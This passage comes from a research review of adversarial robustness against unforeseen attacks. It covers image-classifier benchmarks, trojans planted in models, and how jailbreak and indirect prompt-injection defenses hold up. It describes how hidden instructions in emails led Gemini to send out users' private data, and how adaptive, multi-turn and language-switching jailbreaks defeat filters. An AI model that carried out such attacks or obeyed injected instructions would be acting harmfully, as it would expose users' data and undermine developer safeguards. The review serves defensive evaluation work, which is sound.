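| ConvNeXt-base, L_∞ at 4/255 | 76.1 | 22.3 | 2.5 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ViT-base, L_∞ at 4/255 | 76.8 | 25.8 | 8.1 (Kaleidoscope) |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, none | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.2 (Snow) |

Kang and colleagues conclude from the ResNet-50 results that L_2 training is a stronger baseline than L_∞ training, but the whole advantage comes from one attack, JPEG. The L_2 model kept 39.7% accuracy against JPEG and the L_∞ model only 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the L_2 model scored 10.2 and the L_∞ model 10.4. On CIFAR-10, L_2 training scored 45.8 and L_∞ training 41.5, but the difference disappeared when the researchers trained on a generated dataset a thousand times larger (51.2 and 51.5).

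The choice of network made a larger difference than the choice of norm. With L_∞ training at 4/255, ResNet-50 scored 7.9 and ViT-base 25.8, although their training procedures may also have differed. Models without adversarial training improved too. ConvNeXt-V2 adds self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without labels) and a new normalization layer to the original ConvNeXt. At 198 million parameters, it raised UA2 from 10.6 to 19.1. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary progress in computer vision has partly improved robustness to unforeseen attacks. However, ConvNeXt-V2-large failed on every image under the JPEG attack, which limits that conclusion.

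### Methods meant to generalize

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the L_p ball with a limit on estimated perceptual distance. This distance is the difference between a classifier's internal activations for the original and altered images. The attacker may use any image within the limit, and the model trains on the most damaging images the search finds. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method reached a UA2 of 26.2 with 75.0% clean accuracy, compared with 25.0 and 71.6% for the best L_p-trained model. The gain in UA2 is small. Repeating the attacks on two other models with five random seeds gave standard deviations of at most 0.1 points, but this check did not include retraining the models.

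Whether the attacks in the method's original tests were unforeseen depends on the definition. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the perceptual attack used in training already covers a large portion of the attacks used for testing. They define the term using two threat models, a source S that the designer trains against and a target T that the attacker uses. The attacker is foreseen if T lies inside S and unforeseen if T contains all of S and more. By this definition, an attacker who can use either snow or L_∞ noise is unforeseen for an L_∞-trained model, but an attacker who can use only snow is not, because the set of snowy images does not contain the L_∞ ball.

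Dai and colleagues then ask how much worse a model can do on T than on S. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a final layer that turns features into an answer, and define the variation of h over a threat model N as

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

This is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. If L_S and L_T are the expected losses under the worst attack in each set, then

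L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T),

where ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the model's output and σ how fast the output changes with the features. The reason is that the worst image in S also belongs to T. Its features can therefore differ from those of the worst image in T by at most the variation over T, and the two constants convert that distance into a difference in loss.

Because the designer cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T, variation regularization adds a penalty for V(h, S) to the training loss. This assumes that features that vary little over S will also vary little over T, which nobody can verify for an unseen attack. Low variation is also not enough by itself, since a model that gives every image the same features has zero variation but classifies at chance. Combined with perceptual adversarial training, the penalty raised UA2 from 26.2 to 29.5 on the 100 classes but lowered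 clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

Two other methods did well on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. One of them, PixMix, mixes training pictures with complex patterns such as fractals. On its own it scored 15.0, but adding it to L_∞ training at 4/255 raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1. Accuracy on ordinary images, which usually falls when robustness improves, rose from 89.3% to 91.4%. At 8/255, adding PixMix raised UA2 from 41.4 to 47.4.

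Meta Noise Generation trains a second network to produce noise that helps the classifier resist several L_p attacks at once. It scored 51.1. The main text compares this with 21.4 for an L_2-trained model, but the appendix also lists an L_∞-trained model at 39.8, which is a fairer comparison and gives a gain of 11.3 points. The paper also reports a stronger baseline, another L_2-trained model that scored 45.8.

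### When the attacker chooses the attack

Like mUAR, UA2 is an average, so it can hide an attack that defeats a model almost every time. The L_∞-trained ViT-base has a UA2 of 25.8, but its accuracy falls to 8.1% under Kaleidoscope, so its worst-case accuracy over all eight attacks can be no higher. ConvNeXt-V2-large has a higher UA2 than the L_2-trained ResNet-50, but each has almost no accuracy left under its most damaging attack.

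Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured the worst case for each image directly. They trained CIFAR-10 models against either L_2 or L_∞ attacks, with and without several penalties on unstable outputs. They tested the models on twelve attacks: the eight core attacks, L_2, L_∞, the warping attack StAdv and a recoloring attack. Average accuracy ranged from 44% to 52%, but fell to between 0.1% and 8.4% when the attacker could choose the most damaging of the twelve for each image.

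The penalties helped. For L_2 training, variation regularization raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 48.9% and worst-case accuracy from just 0.1% to 5.4%. The best worst-case result, 8.4%, came from L_∞ training with a penalty on how much random noise changes the output. Compared with L_∞ training alone, this model scored higher on ImageNet-UA, both on average and in the worst case, but it was less accurate on clean images (78.0% versus 85.5%) and under L_∞ attack (40.6% versus 51.0%). A designer who tested only on L_∞ attacks would therefore have rejected it.

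In another experiment, the same researchers used a stronger penalty on the distance between a model's outputs for clean and attacked images. An L_2-trained model's accuracy against StAdv, an attack not used in its training, rose from 2.1% to 48.2%. Its worst-case accuracy over four attacks rose from 1.2% to 31.3%. The StAdv attack ran for only 20 search steps, so a gain this large would be more convincing if it held up under a longer search.

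Their main proposal is to update a model whenever a new attack becomes known. Brief further training on StAdv alone raised an L_2-trained model's accuracy against it from 2.1% to 54.5%, but reduced accuracy against L_2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty, the updated model kept 62.2% accuracy against L_2 attacks. Such updates may be faster than training from scratch, but they are still reactive.

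### A stronger search

DINOv2 has the highest UA2 in the table and also appeared to resist L_∞ attacks, with 15.3% accuracy under PGD at ε = 4/255. Kang and colleagues retested it with components of AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. A version of PGD that adjusts its step size reduced accuracy to 0.8%, and adding a version that targets specific wrong classes reduced it to 0.0%. The same attacks lowered the L_∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

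When ε rose from 2/255 to 8/255 in the original PGD results, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 23.9%, as one would expect with four times the budget. DINOv2's fell only from 16.7% to 14.4%, which already suggested that PGD was failing to use the larger budget.

The core attacks also search with PGD, so UA2 scores may be too high, especially for DINOv2. This is an inference, because the paper reports no UA2 scores under the stronger search. The JPEG result is the most suspect because that attack also works within an L_∞ limit, though on compression coefficients, and DINOv2's 14.3% accuracy against it is close to the 15.3% that disappeared on retesting. If a better search reduced the JPEG accuracy to zero and changed nothing else, DINOv2's UA2 would fall from 27.7 to 25.9, almost the same as the 25.8 of ViT-base, the best adversarially trained model. DINOv2's lead is therefore uncertain.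 Evaluators could adapt the stronger search to the core attacks, since the hidden variables also have an L_p limit.

Scoring UA2 only at the medium size could also hide changes in how defenses rank at other sizes. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that changing ε reorders nearly every defense in rankings based on AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, 17 defenses moved by at least five places under L_2 attacks. Their experiments cover only L_p attacks, but UA2 rankings could change in the same way. Publishing the low and high scores as well would reveal some of these changes.

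### Held-out attacks in image research, 2025–2026

Recent claims of protection against unknown attacks often concern attacks that closely resemble known ones. In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a network to remove adversarial changes from images before classification. They report average defense rates above 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet, including against "unknown types" of attack. However, the attacks were all L_∞-bounded and were new mainly in the substitute model the attacker used to prepare the images. They were also not adaptive, since the attacker never used the defended system or its outputs.

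*Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) tested a detector that did worse on an attack less similar to the one it was trained on. The detector was trained on images from the fast gradient sign method. Its macro-F1 score (a measure of detection quality averaged over classes) was 99.25% on other gradient-based attacks and 84.39% on TIPIM, which the paper associates with physical perturbations.

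A defense that works against attackers unaware of it can also become much less effective once they learn about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple defenses for AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. Compressing each image as a JPEG gave 40.0% accuracy under an attacker unaware of the compression. An adaptive attacker, who approximated the gradient through the compression step, reduced this to 8.3%. For a defense that adds random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the figures are imprecise, but both drops are large. They are a reason to withhold judgment on MAPE until someone attacks it adaptively, though they do not show that it would fail in the same way.

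Some recent work tests adaptive attacks but does less to test unforeseen ones. The defense in *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) guesses what kind of attack an image contains, then sends the image to a part of the network trained for that kind. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.2% over seven attacks, two of them L_p attacks and five that change colors. Xie and colleagues also tried an attacker who deliberately misleads the guessing step. But the defense had trained on all seven attack types, so the average does not measure robustness to unforeseen attacks.

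The results for PUAT, a rival method in the comparison, come closer to a held-out test because PUAT was not trained on the color attacks. It is trained on images from a generative model and is designed to resist attacks without a fixed distance limit. Its accuracy was 54.3% against L_2 attacks but only 1.2% against ACE, which shifts colors across the whole image, and 3.5% against another color attack.

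*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) offers mathematical guarantees for a detector and reports tests against adaptive attackers. The detector compares an image's features with those of a copy whose pixel values have been rounded to prime numbers according to a secret key. The guarantees apply to changes added to the pixels within an L_∞ limit, so they do not by themselves cover warping or large polygons.

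All of these tests start from an existing image. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) instead searched an image generator's inputs for pictures that two L_∞-trained classifiers labeled differently. The search used only the classifiers' outputs, so hidden gradients could not obstruct it. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these images.

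The four classifiers used in the search agreed with people about 50% of the time on images designed to make each disagree with another model. This figure is largely a result of the design, because when two models give opposite answers, any person's choice matches exactly one of them. Results from 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to create the images, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images weren't tailored to these 17 models, so a search aimed at each one could find larger disagreements.

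## What the argument means for language models and more advanced systems (2023–2026)

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Kang and colleagues argue that robustness to unforeseen attacks matters beyond image classifiers. They expect advanced AI systems to be creative optimizers that could attack software and other AI systems through weaknesses the defenders don't yet know about, known as "zero-day" attacks. Malicious people could also use AI to design biological weapons that evade detection, so tools that screen for biological threats would need classifiers that withstand unforeseen attacks.

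Their other concern is proxy objectives, measurable scores that stand in for what developers want. One example is the score from a network trained to predict which answers people will approve of. Training a system to maximize that score is much like an attacker's search for images that raise a classifier's loss, and may produce outputs that score well but are bad. Kang and colleagues write that extreme optimization of a fragile proxy could lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that better robustness could in some cases reduce existential risk.

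These are inferences, since no experiment in the paper involves an AI attacker, a screening tool or a proxy objective. The paper shows that image classifiers that resist one type of attack often fail against others. Its closest evidence on proxies is the DINOv2 result, in which apparent robustness to L_∞ attacks disappeared under a stronger search. Most of the appendix uses "may" and "could", but one answer states that the work "directly reduces risks from proxy gaming and bioterrorism". That goes too far, because revealing a weakness with a benchmark doesn't repair it. The appendix also mentions the possible downside that more robust proxies could make reward-based training more effective and so speed up general AI capabilities.

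### Training against changes to a hidden layer

An early attempt to carry the idea over to language models came from Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input. Latent adversarial training changes the activations of a hidden layer instead, a technique that other researchers had already used against L_p attacks. Split the network into a first part f, which turns an input x into hidden activations, and a second part g, which turns those activations into an answer. The designer then solves

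min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖_p ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ),

where θ contains the parameters of both parts. Ordinary adversarial training has g( f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ) in the same place.

Hidden layers may represent concepts more compactly than pixels or words do, so a small change to their activations might trigger a failure even if nobody has found an input that does. Some of the resulting activations cannot arise from any real input, so this method also targets failures that could never happen.

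Casper and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 in which they had planted eight trojans, hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. They fine-tuned the network for one epoch on clean ImageNet images, using either latent or ordinary adversarial training, and tested it on 18 attacks from the ImageNet-UA collection that neither method had used in training. Making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on clean images, so they plotted robustness against clean accuracy for many saved versions of the model and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. The gain in this area from latent training was 68% larger than the gain from ordinary adversarial training.

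The 18 attacks may not have been fully held out. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb based on clean and robust performance, and if they measured robustness with the same attacks, those results influenced the design.

Most versions of the model trained on L_p attacks were less robust to the 18 attacks than the model was before that training. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, found that L_∞ training raised a ResNet-50's UA2. Casper and colleagues consider the results compatible because some of their own runs and saved versions did improve. Together, the results show that L_p training can help but does not do so reliably. The short fine-tuning may also explain part of the difference.

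The advantage nearly vanished on text. Casper and colleagues used human-written adversarial examples for a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured. Latent training improved the area under the curve by only 1.1% more than adversarial training on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model.

For text generation, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text with eight planted trojans, then trained it further on desirable text alone so that it would forget the rest. On one dataset, latent training made the model forget undesirable text with less damage to its other abilities. On the other, the desirable and undesirable texts were too similar to reveal a difference between the methods.

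Latent training removed trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on the other, although the trojans were identical. With some settings, both methods and training with random changes to the hidden layer made a trojan more entrenched. A developer who did not know about the trojan would have no way to notice this. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

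### Jailbreak defenses against unfamiliar attacks

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran something close to an unforeseen-attack test for jailbreaks. Most of the defenses they studied were designed to stop attacks that add machine-optimized strings to a prompt, but the test used prompts that read as ordinary language. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, producing 13,800 evaluation records. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defense assumes about an attack and what pattern would appear if the assumption were false.

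The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each of the five defenses that handle single prompts. Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 have their own columns because the other four models refused every prompt even without a defense.

| Defense | Assumption about the attack | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3 | 24.0 | 56.0 |
| SmoothLLM | Random character changes break it | 15.2 | 38.0 | 49.0 |
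| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes it | 13.2 | 20.0 | 43.0 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking and refilling words removes it | 10.7 | 36.0 | 28.0 |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording breaks it | 16.0 | 32.0 | 62.5 |
| Perplexity filter | Its text is statistically unusual | 11.5 | 11.0 | 52.0 |

No defense helped consistently. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records because the prompts were fluent. The attack success rate was the same whether Erase-and-Check deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as expected if the harmful intent is spread throughout the text. Self-Denoised Smoothing gave the clearest benefit, halving the attack success rate on Granite.

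Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defenses sometimes make models less safe, since the attack success rate rose in 11 of 30 model-defense pairs. Some of these increases are probably noise. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter can only block a prompt or let it through, so neither should help an attacker, but the success rate rose in five of their twelve pairs, once by 11 points. Variation between runs or mistakes by the automated judge would explain those increases better than the defenses do. The 14-point rise for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM is weak evidence of harm, because its p-value is about 0.03 without correction for the number of comparisons.

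The sixth defense monitors whole conversations and is meant to stop those in which an attacker splits a harmful request across several harmless-looking messages. It raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak, and in 15.1% of those that did not. Its designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark. The comparison is not entirely fair, because their paper did not specify a stopping rule and Pratap and colleagues had to supply one. The models' own refusals also transferred poorly. DeepSeek-r1 had refused all 100 single prompts but complied in 75.7% of the longer conversations.

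All these attacks were public and none was adaptive, so an attacker who knew the defense could probably do better.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematization of jailbreak research, compared five defenses against 13 attacks on two small models. They score a defense by the relative reduction in attack success,

(α − α_d) / α,

where α is the success rate without the defense and α_d the rate with it. LlamaGuard, a classifier that screens prompts, scored 100% against two of the attacks on Llama-3-8B and 0% against two others. The best defense, Hidden State Guard, looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal activations. On Mistral-7B its scores average 88% over the 13 attacks, but it scored only 32% against an attack spread over several messages and 20% against one that switches languages. As with mUAR and UA2, the average hides the worst cases.

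The same gap appears in models without added defenses. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, succeeded 23.2% of the time on average, but the rate for individual methods ranged from 1.0% to 79.5%. Xu and colleagues break down their scores by attack, not by what each defense was trained on, so the scores show that protection is uneven but not how much of it transferred to new attacks.

### Gemini and attacks that adapt

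The most direct evidence on transfer comes from Google DeepMind. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email. In their tests, the attacker wanted the model to send out private data, such as a passport number, from the conversation. An attack succeeds if the model makes the call that sends the data, so scoring it requires no subjective judgment.

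In every setting, at least one of three automated attack methods succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of test cases, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to produce. Shi and colleagues then tried eight added defenses, first with attacks prepared against the undefended model and then with adaptive ones. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of 24 combinations. They did worse in the other eight, possibly because the defense made successful attacks harder to find without making the model safer, so a careful test needs both kinds of attack.

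For Gemini 2.5, Google added successful attacks and correct responses to the training data. Shi and colleagues first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts whose attacks had been optimized against Gemini 2.0, using tools absent from the adversarial training. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then let the three attack methods work against Gemini 2.5 itself, with these success rates in percent:

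| Task | In adversarial training? | Model | TAP | Actor Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes | Gemini 2.0 | 99.8 | 66.2 | 74.8 |
| Email | Yes | Gemini 2.5 | 53.6 | 40.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | No | Gemini 2.0 | 100 | 96.8 | 98.6 |
| Calendar | No | Gemini 2.5 | 94.6 | 59.6 | 0 |

Training on the email tool fully protected the calendar tool against Beam Search but barely protected it against TAP. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

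This is still not a full test of unforeseen attacks, because the training data came from the same three methods. Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training may offer some protection against unknown attacks, but that the amount of protection is "unquantifiable". They recommend combining it with other defenses. When they warned the model in its prompt not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. They caution that such a warning may be overfitted to simple attacks and would hinder users who want the model to share their data.

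Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss in Gemini's general abilities after adversarial training, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers usually lose accuracy on unmodified images.

### How far the comparison with images holds

One can object that ImageNet-UA has little to do with attacks on language models, because a jailbreak lacks the correct label and distortion size that an attacked photograph has. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how far one prompt is from another, or to decide when a new wording counts as a new type of attack. Whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of opinion.

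Attack success rates are also hard to compare. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests. Attacks in rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. When another language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. Of 50 answers reviewed from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

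The number of attempts matters as well. If every attempt has an independent success probability p, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1%, this gives about 60% for 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any attack. The model refused every request when asked once, but after 100 tries per request, the stricter judge found at least one successful answer for half of them.

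Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, accept nearly all of these differences but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that robustness is harder to define, achieve and evaluate without a distortion limit or a formal definition of success. Researchers cannot search automatically for the worst prompt as they can for the worst image, and human experts still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the search was poor. They also consider the view that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent because a model should never give certain answers whatever the context, but reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

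The objection rules out carrying over the scores, because a UAR for jailbreaks would need calibrated attack sizes that do not exist. The drop from 68% to 1.1% in Casper and colleagues' results is a reason not to assume that the methods carry over either. The objection is much weaker against the claim that tests on familiar attacks overstate safety. The Gemini experiment supports that claim, and it measures success exactly without needing a distortion size.

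Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want scientific understanding should work on narrower problems with formal definitions, like those L_p balls once provided for images. That would make results comparable, but it would also bring back the original difficulty that real attackers need not stay within the definition.

### Recent results for Claude

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, now cover more than fixed lists of known attacks. They include sections on outside testers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for attacks they find. A bounty comes closer than any benchmark to testing unforeseen attacks, because the developer does not choose their form.

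Reported success rates for prompt injection are low and have been falling. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result up to that time on an external test by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then did better. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario is an independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can reach many users would still find such a rate worthwhile.

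Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but that safety instructions in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) made these responses less frequent.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an outside check on jailbreaks, applied four families of automated attack to 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three judge models reviewed every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks, which revise a prompt over repeated attempts.

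These results are hard to reconcile with the title of Rando and colleagues' paper if "progress" means making attacks rarer and more expensive. They fit better with the paper's distinction between average and worst-case security, because Rando and colleagues see hardly any improvement in the worst case. Developers have also been cautious about the worst case. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Shi and colleagues wrote that training alone cannot fully solve it.

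### What a robustness claim should state

Readers can judge how far a robustness claim extends only if they know which attacks were used in training and which were held out. For language models, they also need to know how the held-out attacks differ from the training attacks, because a new tool, a new language and a new search method test different things. Google held out the calendar tool but none of the three attack methods, so its results are better evidence about new tools than about new methods.

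The attacker's knowledge can change a result more than the choice of defense does. In a test by Kang and colleagues, a small ConvNeXt-V2 model averaged 67.7% accuracy on the eight core attacks when the attacker had optimized the images against a different network. When the attacker could use the model's own gradients, the same model's accuracy on the same types of attack was 12.2%.

Evaluations also need to state how many attempts an attacker gets. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The 17.8% rate does not predict the 78.6% rate, because independent attempts at 17.8% would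 almost certainly have succeeded long before the 200th. Developers therefore have to measure repeated attempts directly. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this cumulative failure rate, along with an explicit definition of success and evidence that the judge applies it correctly.

The claim should give the worst result next to any average. For Gemini 2.5, a complete version could read: "We trained the model on attacks from three automated methods, including attacks through the email tool. We held out the calendar tool but no attack method. The attacker could query the model while preparing an attack, and used 2,160 queries for the most successful attack. Across six combinations of task and method, attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time on average and 94.6% in the worst case."
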